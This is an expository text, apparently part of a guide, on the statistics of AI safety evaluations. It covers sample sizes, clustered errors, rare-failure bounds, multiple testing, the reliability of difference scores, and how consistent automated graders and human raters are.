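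Sampling several responses per prompt reduces the number of prompts a comparison needs but increases the total number of responses. If new prompts cost nothing, a team should use as many as its budget allows and collect one response to each, because a new prompt reduces both kinds of noise. *Language Model Maps for Prompt-Response Distributions via Log-Likelihood Vectors* (2026) proves the same result for a different quantity, a measure of how far apart two models are.

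Good prompts do cost something, though, especially if an expert has to write them. The cheapest design has

K = √[(cost of a prompt ÷ cost of a response in both arms) × (response variance ÷ prompt variance)]

If a prompt costs ten times as much as generating and grading one response in each arm, K, the number of responses per prompt in each arm, should be about 5. If the costs are equal, one response per prompt is about as good as two. When no more prompts are available, the only option is to sample more responses per prompt. With 150 prompts and one response each, the minimum detectable effect is about 6.8 points, so the comparison is too weak to reliably detect the example's 5-point difference. Three responses per prompt are just enough. With fewer than about 86 prompts, even unlimited responses would not give 80% power to detect that difference.

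Larsen recommends one response per prompt at a temperature of zero, three at low temperatures and more at higher ones. That advice suits a researcher who wants to know whether a model refuses a particular request. A comparison of average failure rates may not need as many responses per prompt, since errors on individual prompts partly cancel in the average.

Treating repeated responses to a prompt as if each answered a new prompt makes the standard error too small. With 105 prompts and ten responses each, the calculated standard error would be 0.9 points instead of the correct 1.8. Miller recommends averaging the responses to each prompt first and calculating the standard error from those averages.

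Miller advises against lowering the temperature to remove response noise, because this changes the behaviour under test and may only shift the noise from responses to prompts. If a model fails one prompt 60% of the time and another 40% of the time at its normal temperature, it may always fail the first and never fail the second at zero. The prompts then differ more from one another. Wang's measurements on a test of code understanding fit this account. Most of the noise came from responses at a temperature of 0.8 and from prompts at 0.2, but the total was about the same.

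### When prompts come in families

A safety test with 500 prompts may consist of 50 harmful requests, each worded in ten ways. If the intervention works on one wording it probably works on the others, so the 500 prompts carry less information than 500 unrelated ones would. Miller recommends clustered standard errors, which economists and other social scientists use for data of this kind. They add a term for the similarity within each family:

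clustered standard error² = ordinary standard error² + (1 ÷ n²) × Σ(dᵢ − d̄)(dⱼ − d̄)

In a paired comparison, dᵢ is the difference score on prompt i, d̄ is the average difference, n is the number of prompts, and the sum covers every ordered pair of different prompts from the same family. If the difference scores within a family tend to fall on the same side of the average, the products are mostly positive and the standard error grows. Miller calculated the clustered and ordinary standard errors for individual models on three tests. The clustered standard error was three times the ordinary one on a test that asks many questions about each passage, but only 10% larger on another reading test.

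For planning, the corresponding quantity is the design effect, by which the number of prompts must be multiplied. It equals 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of prompts in a family and ρ is the correlation between difference scores within it. With five wordings per request and a ρ of 0.3, the design effect is 2.2, so the running example needs about 600 prompts, from 120 different requests, instead of 275.

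Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, tested how well this works on real results, including a data set of school mathematics problems made from templates by changing names and numbers. Over repeated draws of 100 problems, a model's score had a standard deviation of 2.7 points when every problem came from a different template, and 9.2 points when ten templates supplied ten problems each. With ten templates, ordinary 95% confidence intervals, which don't account for templates, contained the right score only 51% of the time.

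Clustered methods need a reasonable number of families. When Qiu resampled whole templates, a method closely related to clustered standard errors, the intervals contained the true value 85% of the time with ten templates. Coverage was 53% for programming tasks from only two software projects and zero for tasks from a single project, because one project contains no information about how projects differ. Estimating ρ from earlier results and widening the ordinary intervals accordingly brought coverage to between 93% and 98% on the concentrated sets of mathematics problems. Qiu studied the scores of single systems, but difference scores may be less alike within a family, since pairing removes whatever made the whole family easy or hard in both arms.

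Even a small correlation matters in a large family. Kotawala analysed the ten leading models on MMLU-Pro, a test with 12,032 questions in 14 subjects, or about 860 per subject. For the models in fourth and fifth place, the correlation between difference scores within a subject was only 0.036. The design effect was still 31.5, which raised the number of questions needed to detect the gap between the two models from 432 to 13,621. This correction is appropriate if the 14 subjects stand for a wider range of subjects, but not needed if only those 14 are of interest. Safety researchers face the same choice with categories of harm.

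### When failures are few

The formulas so far rely on a normal approximation, which works badly in small samples. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated tests for models whose true success rates were spread evenly between 0 and 1. With 100 questions, 95% intervals based on the approximation contained the true rate 92.5% of the time. The intervals were also too narrow for small paired comparisons and for clustered questions, even when clustered standard errors were used. They recommend the Wilson interval, which is available in standard software, or a simple Bayesian interval for a single rate, and a Bayesian method that accounts for the pairing for small paired comparisons.

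The approximation does much worse than that average when failures are rare. The estimated standard error is the square root of p(1 − p) ÷ n, where p is the observed failure rate and n is the number of prompts. When no failures are observed, the standard error is zero and the interval is from 0 to 0. If the true failure rate is 1%, this will happen in 37% of studies with 100 prompts.

A better limit follows directly from the probabilities. If the true rate is p, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. The upper 95% limit is the value of p at which that chance drops to 5%:

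upper limit = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3 ÷ n

If n independent trials produce no failures, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is about 3 ÷ n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. The limit is therefore about 3% after 100 trials without a failure and 1% after 300. Ten responses to each of 30 prompts do not count as 300 trials, because responses to the same prompt are not independent. The formula also assumes that the grader catches every failure. If it catches only 60% of them, the limit rises to 5 ÷ n.

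Seeing no failures with an intervention is not in itself evidence that it had an effect. If a model fails on 3 of 300 prompts without the intervention and on none with it, the outcomes differ on only three prompts, and the exact version of McNemar's test gives a p-value of 0.25.

### Testing many interventions or metrics

Kotawala applied the sample-size formula to 40 comparisons that readers could make from a public leaderboard: every pair of five models on each of four tests. In 11 of the 40, the test had too few questions to detect a gap of the size shown with 80% power. These 11 included all seven gaps of 2 points or less and four of the ten gaps between 2 and 5 points, but no larger gaps.

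A comparison can miss this target and still be statistically significant. A gap has to be 2.8 standard errors wide to meet the target but only 1.96 to be significant. On one test with 10,042 questions, two models were 0.46 points apart, with a p-value of 0.049, yet the test had only about half the questions that the target requires. The count also doesn't mean that 11 rankings are wrong. Kotawala acknowledges that the calculation adds nothing to the p-value for any single pair. It is more useful as a guide to how large a test must be if people are going to interpret small gaps.

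That count treats each comparison as if it were the only one. A team that tests ten useless interventions independently at the 5% level has a 40% chance of at least one significant result. The chance is the same for one useless intervention tested on ten unrelated metrics. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the significance level by the number of tests. For ten tests the level becomes 0.5%, and the running example needs about 470 paired prompts instead of 275. Dividing the level by 40 raises the number of Kotawala's comparisons below target from 11 to 14.

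Holm's method gives the same protection as Bonferroni and loses less power. It compares the smallest p-value with 0.05 ÷ m, where m is the number of tests, the next smallest with 0.05 ÷ (m − 1), and so on, stopping at the first p-value that exceeds its threshold. With p-values of 0.004, 0.02 and 0.03, Bonferroni would count only the first as significant, since its threshold is 0.017 for all three, while Holm would count all three. The Benjamini–Hochberg method is more lenient than either. It limits the expected share of false positives among the results declared significant, which may be good enough for a first screening of many interventions if the team retests the ones that pass on new prompts.

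The correction for multiple comparisons has to cover every test the researchers ran, including those they leave out of the paper. Chandrahas reanalysed published accuracies of nine models on a general knowledge test of 14,042 questions and corrected for all 36 pairs, not only the eight pairs of neighbours in the ranking. Three of the eight gaps between neighbours were not significant. Only total scores were available, so Chandrahas could not use a paired test, which might have found more of the gaps significant.

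A stricter threshold also makes harm harder to detect. A developer who measures one intended benefit and nine possible side effects, and corrects for all ten tests, is more likely to miss a real side effect. A more cautious approach is to name the intended benefit in advance, test it at the usual threshold, and report the side effects with uncorrected confidence intervals, accepting that some apparent harms will be due to chance.

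Repeatedly checking results as they come in is another form of multiple testing. When there is no real effect, a team that keeps adding prompts until p falls below 0.05 will find one far more than 5% of the time. Some methods let a team look as often as it likes, but Kotawala found that one of them roughly doubled the number of questions needed for the MMLU-Pro comparisons. A team can avoid that increase by fixing the number of prompts beforehand.

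## Can a comparison be powerful when its difference scores are unreliable?

Giving both arms the same prompts increases power most when a prompt's score in one arm closely predicts its score in the other. But the better the prediction, the less reliable the difference scores tend to be. Psychologists argued about this for decades because it seems to mean that a test can be powerful even when its measurements are poor.

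The reliability of a difference score is the share of its variance that comes from true scores. A prompt's true score in an arm is now the average it would get over many responses, each graded separately. The error therefore includes inconsistency in both the model's responses and the grader's scores.

### What subtraction removes

Suppose the scores in both arms have the same variance σ² and the same reliability ρ, and the errors in one arm are independent of those in the other. Each arm's variance then consists of ρσ² from true differences between prompts and (1 − ρ)σ² from error. The difference scores have a total variance of 2σ²(1 − r), as before, where r is the correlation between the arms. Errors account for 2σ²(1 − ρ) of this, and the remaining 2σ²(ρ − r) is the variance of the true differences. Dividing that by the total gives

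reliability of the difference = (ρ − r) ÷ (1 − r)

The true variance shrinks because subtraction removes whatever the two arms have in common. Suppose one prompt has a true harm score of 6 without the intervention and 5 with it, and a milder prompt has 3 and 2. The prompts are 3 points apart in each arm, but the true difference between the arms is 1 point for both. Chance errors in the two arms are independent, so subtraction doesn't cancel them and their variances add.

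Under these assumptions r can't exceed ρ, because the arms' scores correlate only through their true scores. If the intervention changes every prompt's true score by the same amount, r equals ρ and the difference scores have a reliability of zero.

Now suppose harm scores have a standard deviation of 1 and a reliability of 0.8, and the intervention lowers the average by 0.2. The number of prompts needed for 80% power is 2.8² × 2(1 − r) ÷ 0.2², or 392(1 − r):

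| Correlation between arms | Variance of true differences | Variance from error | Reliability of the difference | Prompts needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.6 | 0.4 | 0.80 | about 390 |
| 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.33 | 118 |
| 0.8 | 0 | 0.4 | 0 | 79 |

As the reliability of the difference scores falls from 0.8 to zero, the comparison needs only a fifth as many prompts. The amount of error stays the same, but prompt noise, the variation in the intervention's effect from prompt to prompt, disappears.

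Measurements can also be precise when their reliability is zero. Williams and Zimmerman, in *Commentary on the Commentaries of Collins and Humphreys*, imagine six people who all have a true score of 100 on a test whose errors are around a ten-billionth of a point. The reliability of their scores is zero because all of the tiny variance comes from error.

### The dispute

By the 1970s many psychologists distrusted difference scores. Cronbach and Furby (1970), in *How We Should Measure "Change"*, doubted that simply subtracting a pre-treatment score from a post-treatment score was of much use. Overall and Woodward (1975), in *Unreliability of difference scores*, replied that the reliability lost by subtracting was no reason for concern when comparing treatments, because power is greatest when the reliability of the differences is zero.

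Stanny's US Navy report, *Test Reliability and Experimental Power*, sets out the assumptions behind this claim. Overall and Woodward held the measurement error constant and assumed that everyone responds equally to the treatment, as in the last row of the table. J. L. Fleiss objected in 1976 that people do respond differently. If that variation is constant and the measurement error falls, reliability and power rise together. Overall and Woodward replied in *Reassertion of the paradoxical power of tests of significance* (1976) that they didn't need a perfectly uniform effect, since zero reliability was just the extreme case of a continuous relationship.

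Humphreys and Drasgow (1989) resumed the argument in *Some comments on the relation between reliability and statistical power*. They accepted that a difference score with no reliability can support a powerful test, but called this "statistical legerdemain" and thought that people were making too much of it. They pointed out that the reliability of the original scores still affects power directly. For example, if worse grading raised the error variance in each arm from 0.2 to 0.8 in the last row of the table, with the true scores unchanged, the reliability of the original scores would fall from 0.8 to 0.5. The difference scores would still have a reliability of zero, but the comparison would need 314 prompts instead of 79.

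Humphreys and Drasgow also showed that one could define reliability so that power always rises with it. Their most serious objection was that the statistical model behind the paradox rarely suits psychological data.

In *Contradictions Can Never a Paradox Resolve*, Overall agreed that the original scores need to be reliable and noted that the 1975 article had already said so. Unreliable scores correlate less strongly with each other, and without a substantial correlation there is little point in subtracting them. Zero reliability had been a deliberately extreme example, meant to counter a growing belief that researchers should avoid difference scores. Overall rejected the new definition because it would make reliability depend on which treatments a researcher chose to compare. Humphreys and Drasgow (1989), in *Paradoxes, contradictions, and illusions*, responded that a powerful test on difference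 scores requires reliable measurement of the original scores. By then the two sides disagreed more about emphasis and wording than about mathematics.

Difference scores were not Overall's recommendation for every experiment. Suppose researchers randomly assign people to a treatment or control group and measure everyone before and after. If the correlation between the two measurements is below 0.5, subtracting the earlier score adds more noise than it removes. Analysis of covariance, which adjusts for the earlier score only as far as it predicts the later one, is usually more powerful. Researchers who send every prompt to both arms don't face this choice, because each difference score is already a measurement of the intervention's effect.

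Zimmerman, Williams and Zumbo (1993), in *Reliability of measurement and power of significance tests based on differences*, resolved the puzzle with power calculations. For a given average effect and number of prompts, power depends on the total variance of the difference scores, regardless of how much of it is error. Reliability is the proportion of that variance that comes from true variation in the effect. Power therefore can't be inferred from reliability unless either the true variance or the error variance is held fixed. Overall and Woodward had fixed the error variance, and Fleiss had fixed the true variance.

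### Two ways to make differences more reliable

Both cases can start from the middle row of the earlier table, where the correlation is 0.7:

| Change | Variance of true differences | Variance from error | Total variance | Reliability of the difference | Prompts needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.33 | 118 |
| Half as much error | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.50 | 79 |
| Twice the variance in the effect | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.50 | 157 |
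| No variation in the effect | 0 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0 | 79 |

If difference scores have a reliability of one third, halving their error variance or doubling the variance in the effect across prompts raises it to 0.5. But halving the error variance reduces the number of prompts needed for the same power by a third, while doubling the variance in the effect increases it by a third. Two comparisons can also have the same power when one has a reliability of 0.5 and the other zero.

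Zimmerman and Zumbo (2015), in *Resolving the Issue of How Reliability is Related to Statistical Power*, confirmed this by simulation, running 20,000 tests for every point on their power curves. When they raised reliability from 0.5 to 0.8, power increased if they did so by reducing error and decreased if they did so by adding true variation. When they lowered reliability from 0.5 to 0.2, power increased if they removed true variation and decreased if they added error.

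Krajcsi (2026), in *Reliability and statistical power*, attributes the confusion over this simple arithmetic to two meanings of "reliability". People often use the word for the amount of noise in a measurement, but the usual coefficients express that noise relative to the true variation among the things being measured. Krajcsi recommends reducing noise whatever the purpose, and choosing a more uniform sample for comparing averages but a more varied one for studying correlations.

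A team testing a safety intervention will need fewer prompts if it picks ones on which the intervention works about equally well, but its conclusion will cover only prompts of that kind.

Some writers have gone too far and concluded that unreliable measures never harm comparisons of groups. Karvelis and Diaconescu (2025), in *Clarifying the reliability paradox*, quote several examples. For independent groups, they derive the earlier rule that a standardised effect shrinks in proportion to the square root of the reliability. This is correct when the unreliability comes from added error. However, they define the true effect as a multiple of the true standard deviation, so in their formulas a more varied population automatically has a larger raw effect.

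An intervention that lowers harm scores by a fixed 0.2 doesn't fit that description. With separate prompts in each arm, the scores in the example have a true variance of 0.8 and an error variance of 0.2, so their reliability is 0.8 and the comparison needs about 390 prompts per arm. If the team chose more similar prompts, with a true variance of only 0.2, the reliability would drop to 0.5, but the comparison would need 157 prompts per arm.

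So a team shouldn't choose a harm scale just because its reliability coefficient is higher. Stanny notes that the more reliable of two tests is sure to be more powerful when both produce the same true scores, as when one is a longer version of the other. Two scales that define harm differently don't meet this condition. If both scales measure the kind of harm the team cares about, it can choose better by running a small pilot comparison and dividing the average difference by the standard deviation of the difference scores for each scale.

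### How unreliable are difference scores in practice?

The formula (ρ − r) ÷ (1 − r) is pessimistic. Williams and Zimmerman, in *Are Simple Gain Scores Obsolete?*, argue that textbooks gave difference scores a bad name by assuming equal variances and equal reliabilities, which is the least favourable case. The general version is

reliability of the difference = (σ₁²ρ₁ + σ₂²ρ₂ − 2rσ₁σ₂) ÷ (σ₁² + σ₂² − 2rσ₁σ₂)

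An intervention that prevents most failures also makes the scores in its arm less variable. If it halves their standard deviation from 1 to 0.5, with a reliability of 0.8 in both arms and a correlation of 0.7 between them, the reliability of the difference scores rises from 0.33 to 0.55. Most of the variation in the differences then comes from the scores without the intervention, so subtraction cancels less of it.

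The simple formula also assumes that the errors are independent. Williams and Zimmerman think this is often false, because a random influence may affect two measurements in the same way. For example, a human rater who grades both responses to a prompt in one sitting may be unusually strict with both. Subtraction removes such shared errors, so the differences are more reliable than the formula implies.

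Data from psychology show that an effect can be robust on average while measurements of it in individuals are unreliable. Hedge, Powell and Sumner (2017), in *The reliability paradox*, had students perform well-known laboratory tasks twice, three weeks apart. In the flanker task, a student presses a key to show which way an arrow points while ignoring the arrows around it. Students respond more slowly when the surrounding arrows point the other way, and this delay is a difference score. In the first group, of 47 students, response times had a reliability of 0.74 when the arrows agreed and 0.66 when they conflicted, but the delay had a reliability of only 0.40.

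The typical measurement errors for the two kinds of trial were 24 and 32 milliseconds. If these errors had been independent, the delay would have had an error of 40 milliseconds (the square root of 24² + 32²), but its actual error was 15. Presumably a student who was slow on a particular day was slow on both kinds of trial, and much of the error therefore cancelled. The reliability still fell because the true differences between students shrank even more.

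A task in which small letters form a large one provides an even clearer case. People usually recognise the large letter faster. Among 40 students, the size of this advantage had an estimated reliability of zero, so a student's result in one session did not predict their result in the next. But Hedge and colleagues describe the average effect as highly robust, with a similar size in each session. They suggest that experimenters have favoured tasks of this kind because everyone responds in much the same way.

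Robust effects can be reliable, though. *Calibration of cognitive tests to address the reliability paradox for decision-conflict tasks* (2023) describes redesigned decision-conflict tasks that measured individual differences reliably in fewer than 100 trials each. Krajcsi also warns that studies of the reliability paradox have mostly chosen tasks scored by subtraction, so nobody knows whether robust effects are usually unreliable.

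### A clear average from unclear prompts

Prompts take the place of people in a safety comparison. In the running example with a perfect grader, 7% of prompts produce a failure only without the intervention, 2% only with it, and 3% in both arms. The following situation would give exactly these figures:

- One prompt in twelve makes the model fail 60% of the time in both arms.
- Another one in twelve makes it fail 60% of the time without the intervention and never with it.
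- The remaining prompts never make it fail.

The intervention therefore completely fixes half of the dangerous prompts, has no effect on the other half, and makes no prompt worse.

With 275 prompts and one response per prompt in each arm, researchers would have 80% power to detect the improvement. Five or six prompts would fail only with the intervention, all by chance, but researchers might report them as cases in which it backfired. About 19 prompts would fail only without the intervention, but five or six of these would be prompts that it does not affect. Of the roughly 23 prompts that the intervention fixes, about nine would show no difference because the model happened to answer safely in both arms.

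The reliability of these difference scores can be calculated from the two kinds of noise described earlier. Prompt noise is the variance of the true differences, here 0.0275, and response noise is the error variance, 0.06. The reliability is 0.0275 ÷ 0.0875, or 0.31. With ten responses per prompt in each arm, the error variance falls to 0.006 and the reliability rises to 0.82. With 105 prompts, this design has the same power to detect the average effect and also gives a reasonable idea of the difference on each prompt.

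Repetition improves measurements of people in the same way. *A measure of reliability convergence to select and optimize cognitive tasks* uses data from more than 250 participants to show how the reliability of different tasks increases with the number of trials. People get tired or learn the task as they repeat it, but a model that starts a fresh conversation each time has no memory of its previous attempts.

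If the effect is the same for every prompt, collecting more responses makes each prompt's difference score more precise but never more reliable, because there are no true differences between prompts. In the case where r is 0.8, the intervention improves the score on every prompt by exactly 0.2. The error in a measured difference has a standard deviation of 0.63, so if errors are normally distributed, scores would appear to get worse on about 38% of prompts. In the case where r is 0.7, the true effect varies between prompts. If it is also normally distributed, scores truly get worse on 33% of prompts and appear to get worse on 40%.

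Researchers who counted the intervention's apparent failures would therefore get almost the same answer whether it harmed no prompts (38%) or a third of them (40%). They could distinguish the two cases by repeating the whole comparison on the same prompts with fresh responses. The correlation between the two sets of difference scores estimates their reliability, and it would be about zero if the effect was uniform and about 0.33 if it varied this much.

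### When the reliability of differences matters

A developer may want to know which prompts an intervention made worse, perhaps to repair it before release. This requires reliable difference scores. If the true effects and the errors are both normally distributed, the best estimate for a single prompt is

estimated true difference = average difference + reliability × (measured difference − average difference)

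If the average improvement is 0.2 and the reliability is 0.33, a prompt that appears to get worse by 0.4 has an estimated true change of about zero. If the reliability is zero, the best estimate for every prompt is the average improvement.

The developer can retest suspicious prompts using only new responses, because the original responses made those prompts look suspicious partly by chance. In the running example, a prompt that failed only with the intervention has a real failure rate of 60% in both arms, so a single new pair of responses has a 0.4 × 0.6, or 24%, chance of showing the same pattern. Twenty new responses in each arm would usually show that the two failure rates are similar.

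Reliability also matters to researchers who want to explain why an intervention works better on some prompts than on others. They might correlate the difference scores with another variable, such as the length of the prompt. Unreliable scores weaken the correlation:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of one variable × reliability of the other)

Suppose the true correlation between prompt length and improvement is 0.3, and the difference scores have a reliability of 0.33. Length has no measurement error, so the expected observed correlation is 0.17. Detecting it with 80% power takes about 260 prompts, compared with 85 if the difference scores were perfectly reliable. Detecting the average effect in the same data takes only 118 prompts. A team could easily establish that the intervention works, find no correlation with length, and wrongly conclude that length makes no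 difference.

Psychologists met this problem when they tested whether different tasks measure the same kind of self-control. Hedge and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.14 between the delay in the flanker task and a similar delay in the Stroop task, where people name the colour of a word that may spell a different colour. Correcting for unreliability raised the estimate to 0.25. They caution that the corrected figure is also a sample estimate and that they didn't intend it for statistical inference.

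Ranking interventions raises the same problem. The units are now interventions instead of prompts, and reliability is the share of the variance in their measured gains that comes from true differences between them. Suppose a team tests many interventions that lower the failure rate by 5 points on average, with a standard deviation of 1 point among their true gains. It tests each one on its own set of 275 prompts, as in the running example, so each gain has a standard error of about 1.8 points. Most of the gains will be statistically significant, but the reliability of the ranking is only 1 ÷ (1 + 1.8²), or 0.24. An intervention that is truly 2 points better than another will rank below it about one time in five.

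Raising that reliability to 0.8 would take about 3,500 prompts per intervention. The team would need fewer if it tested all the interventions on the same prompts and compared them with a single set of responses from the unmodified model. Any error in those shared responses would raise or lower all the gains by the same amount, leaving their order unchanged.

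## How reliable are automated graders and human raters?

Part of the error in any safety score comes from the grader. Researchers can check a grader by having it score the same responses again, or by comparing its verdicts with those of other graders or with reference labels. A grader can do well on one check and badly on another. For example, a grader that calls every response acceptable will always repeat its verdicts, and it will agree perfectly with any other grader that does the same. It would miss every failure, but in the running example it would still match the reference labels on 90% of responses without the intervention and 95% with it.

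### Three coefficients

For scores on a scale, the usual measure of consistency is the intraclass correlation. Several graders score the same responses, or one grader scores them several times, and the researchers work out how much of the variance lies between responses:

intraclass correlation = variance between responses ÷ (variance between responses + variance between graders + remaining variance)

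The variance between graders reflects how much stricter some are than others on average. The remaining variance covers everything else, such as disagreements about particular responses. This version of the intraclass correlation, ICC(2,1), describes a single score from a single grader. Other versions ignore differences in strictness, so they give a perfect result for two graders who always differ by exactly one point. A paper should therefore state which version it used.

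For yes-or-no verdicts from two raters, researchers often use Cohen's kappa:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is how often the raters would agree if each handed out labels at random, at their usual rates. Kappa is 1 when they always agree and 0 when they agree no more often than chance would produce. Suppose two raters each flag 5% of 1,000 responses and agree on 94% of them:

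| | Second rater flags | Second rater accepts |
|---|---|---|
| First rater flags | 20 | 30 |
| First rater accepts | 30 | 920 |

If two raters each flag 5% of responses and agree on 94% of all responses, chance agreement is 0.05² + 0.95² = 0.905, so kappa is (0.94 − 0.905) ÷ (1 − 0.905), or about 0.37. If each rater flagged half the responses and they still agreed on 94%, chance agreement would be 0.5 and kappa would be 0.88.

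The low kappa reflects a real problem rather than a flaw in the statistic. Of the 50 responses that one rater flags, the other flags only 20. Almost all their agreement is on responses that neither flagged, which matter less in a study of rare failures.

Kappa can also change when the graders' error rates stay the same. Two graders with the error rates of the running example, making their mistakes independently, agree on 82% of responses in both arms. Their kappa is 0.39 without the intervention and 0.25 with it, the same as the reliabilities calculated earlier. Under a fixed rule such as "kappa must be at least 0.3", the same graders would pass in one arm and fail in the other.

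Krippendorff's alpha counts disagreements instead of agreements:

alpha = 1 − observed disagreement ÷ expected disagreement

The expected disagreement is the average disagreement between two ratings drawn at random from all the ratings pooled together. Alpha works for any number of raters, even if each rated only some of the responses, and the researcher can decide how much each kind of disagreement counts. On a ten-point scale, researchers commonly square the difference between scores, so a disagreement between 2 and 8 counts 36 times as much as one between 2 and 3. For the two raters in the table, alpha is 1 − 0.06 ÷ 0.095, which is again about 0.37. Alpha falls when failures are rare, for the same reason kappa does.

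### Does a grader repeat its verdict?

Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, asked two OpenAI models, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini, to choose the better of two answers to each of 29 tasks. Each model judged each pair 50 times, and on average 13.6% of its verdicts on a pair differed from its most frequent one. The rate was 2.9% on about half the tasks and 23.6% on the rest.

These figures probably overstate the inconsistency of a typical safety grader. The tasks tested general quality, and both answers to each task were good. Yagubyan also shuffled the order of the answers between trials, so some of the changes came from a preference for whichever answer appeared first. The two graders were older models from a single company. Setting the temperature to zero reduced the inconsistency to 2.8% for GPT-4o-mini and 7.9% for GPT-4.1-mini.

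Repeating a judgement and taking the majority verdict makes the result more reliable. A single trial matched the majority of all 50 trials 86.6% of the time. Agreement rose to about 90% with three trials, 95% with 11 and 97% with 20, and further trials added little. The less stable half of the tasks needed 15 trials to reach 90%, and even 50 were not enough for 95%. As with repeated responses, a team comparing average failure rates doesn't need to repeat trials until every verdict is settled.

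The majority verdict from 50 trials is only the verdict the grader gives most often, which may be wrong and may depend on the wording of its instructions. When Yagubyan reworded the instructions without changing their meaning, the majority verdict changed in 5 of 20 cases. The two graders' majority verdicts matched on 22 of the 29 tasks, for a kappa of 0.51. Repeating one grader with one set of instructions doesn't show how verdicts vary with the wording or between graders.

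Yagubyan also had the models score each answer from 1 to 10, again 50 times. Repeated scores for the same answer had a standard deviation of only about 0.6 points. The intraclass correlations were still low enough to suggest rather unreliable grading, at 0.58 for GPT-4o-mini and 0.77 for GPT-4.1-mini, partly because nearly all the answers were good (the average scores were 9.3 and 9.4) and so differed little in quality. If the answers' true scores had a standard deviation of 2 points, the same amount of noise would give an intraclass correlation of 0.92.

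### What can a reliability coefficient reveal about a grader?

Zhu provides a more extreme case of a coefficient that depends on the responses. The Kuder–Richardson coefficient, or KR-20, is a measure of internal consistency for checklists. It needs only one grading of each response and no reference labels, so a team can calculate it from data it already has:

KR-20 = [k ÷ (k − 1)] × [1 − Σpⱼ(1 − pⱼ) ÷ variance of the total scores]

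Here k is the number of points on the checklist and pⱼ is the share of responses that the grader credits with point j. If the points are unrelated, the variance of the total scores equals the sum of the variances of the individual points, and KR-20 is zero. KR-20 rises when responses that satisfy one point tend to satisfy the others too.

Zhu's grader checked 180 short science answers against lists of ten points, and 4.72% of its verdicts were wrong. KR-20 was 0.5223 on the grader's verdicts and 0.5231 on the correct verdicts. A perfect grader would therefore also get about 0.52, so KR-20 does not measure the grader's reliability here.

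Zhu acknowledges that the close match is partly luck. Independent errors at the same rates would have lowered the coefficient to about 0.47, but the grader's errors clustered in certain answers and questions, which raised it again. With answers to only 13 questions, the data can't exclude a difference of 0.05 between the two coefficients.

In a simulation, Zhu kept the error rate at 4.72% and changed only how much the answers varied in completeness. KR-20 ranged from 0.01, when every answer had the same chance of containing each point, to 0.68, when some answers were likely to contain nearly all the points and others hardly any. A grader with twice the error rate of another could get almost the same coefficient (0.457 against 0.451) if it graded more varied answers.

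KR-20 describes how the points on a checklist correlate in one set of graded responses. It can't show how much of that correlation is due to the grader, because all the grades come from one grader using one set of instructions. The intraclass correlation, kappa and alpha are more informative because they compare separate gradings, but they also depend on how varied the responses are. A threshold such as 0.7 therefore has no fixed meaning for any of these statistics. Zhu recommends reporting KR-20 alongside the KR-20 calculated from the reference labels for the same responses.

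Reference labels also show where a grader goes wrong, which a single coefficient cannot. In Zhu's data, 5 of the 130 checklist lines accounted for 25 of the 85 errors, so a team could improve the grading considerably by rewriting those five.

### Stable verdicts can be insensitive

A grader should change its verdict only when an edit changes the relevant content. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested this with seven language models that judged whether scientific sentences claimed more than the evidence supported. Some edits changed only the formatting, style or order of a sentence. Others made its claim broader, such as by replacing "in this basin" with "in all basins", or more certain, such as by deleting "may".

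Three people labelled the sentence pairs without knowing which version had been edited. The researchers used only edits that a majority judged to have the intended effect. On average, the seven graders kept their verdict for 94.5% of the edits that should not have mattered, but changed it for only 31.9% of those that should have. The best grader, Claude Haiku 4.5, changed its verdict for 56% of the important edits, and the worst, Llama 4 Scout, for 9%. Graders changed their verdict more often when an edit made a claim broader (38%) than when it made a claim more confident (26%), and least often when it deleted a hedge (21%).

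The high stability is partly a product of the design. Chen and colleagues asked each grader for a numerical score and set the threshold for a change of verdict so that at least 90% of verdicts stayed the same after the irrelevant edits. A lower threshold would have made the graders more sensitive but less stable, so neither the sensitivity figure nor the stability figure means much alone. The stability test also used only 96 edits, because the human annotators couldn't agree on whether adding explanatory phrases changed what a sentence claimed.

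Most of the seven graders were small, inexpensive models, and judging scientific claims is a different task from judging safety. But a safety team could easily run a similar test, for example by reformatting a harmful answer without changing its content, and separately removing the one step that makes the instructions work. A pass-or-fail grader might change its verdict for only a third of the edits that turn a failure into an acceptable response. It would then record at most a third of the benefit of an intervention that works by making such changes, and asking it the same question 50 times would not reveal the problem.

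### When human raters disagree

Reference labels for safety usually come from people, who often disagree about what is safe. *DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023) measured this disagreement by having 123 people in the United States each rate the same 350 conversations, in which people had tried to provoke a chatbot into saying something harmful. Raters answered 16 questions about harm, bias, misinformation and similar problems, and a single "yes" marked the conversation as unsafe. The researchers removed 19 raters for poor work, such as finishing suspiciously quickly or giving every conversation the same label. Of the ratings from the remaining 104 people, 33% were "unsafe", just over 60% were "safe" and 6% were "unsure".

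An in-house safety expert also labelled each conversation, and five other experts checked the label. The expert label differed from the crowd's majority verdict on 34% of conversations. The experts called the conversation unsafe and the crowd called it safe in 30% of all conversations, and the reverse happened in 4%. The chatbot's failure rate is therefore 26 percentage points higher by the experts' labels than by the crowd's. Isolated slips should mostly cancel out among 104 people, so the gap reflects either different standards or a mistake that most of the crowd shared.

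Whether a disagreement between raters counts as error depends on what the researchers want to know. If they want to know whether a response breaks a company's written policy, a rater who misapplies the policy has made an error. But if they are measuring how many people would find the response harmful, a rater who sincerely finds it harmful has given valid data, even if other raters disagree.

Some checks can help to separate sincere disagreement from rater error and poor task design. A rater who changes their verdict on the same response a week later was probably careless or undecided, whereas one who repeats it is more likely to hold a settled view. If a disagreement disappears once the instructions are clearer, the wording probably caused it. Aroyo and colleagues used working speed and answer patterns to find unreliable raters, but say that telling these causes apart still needs more work.

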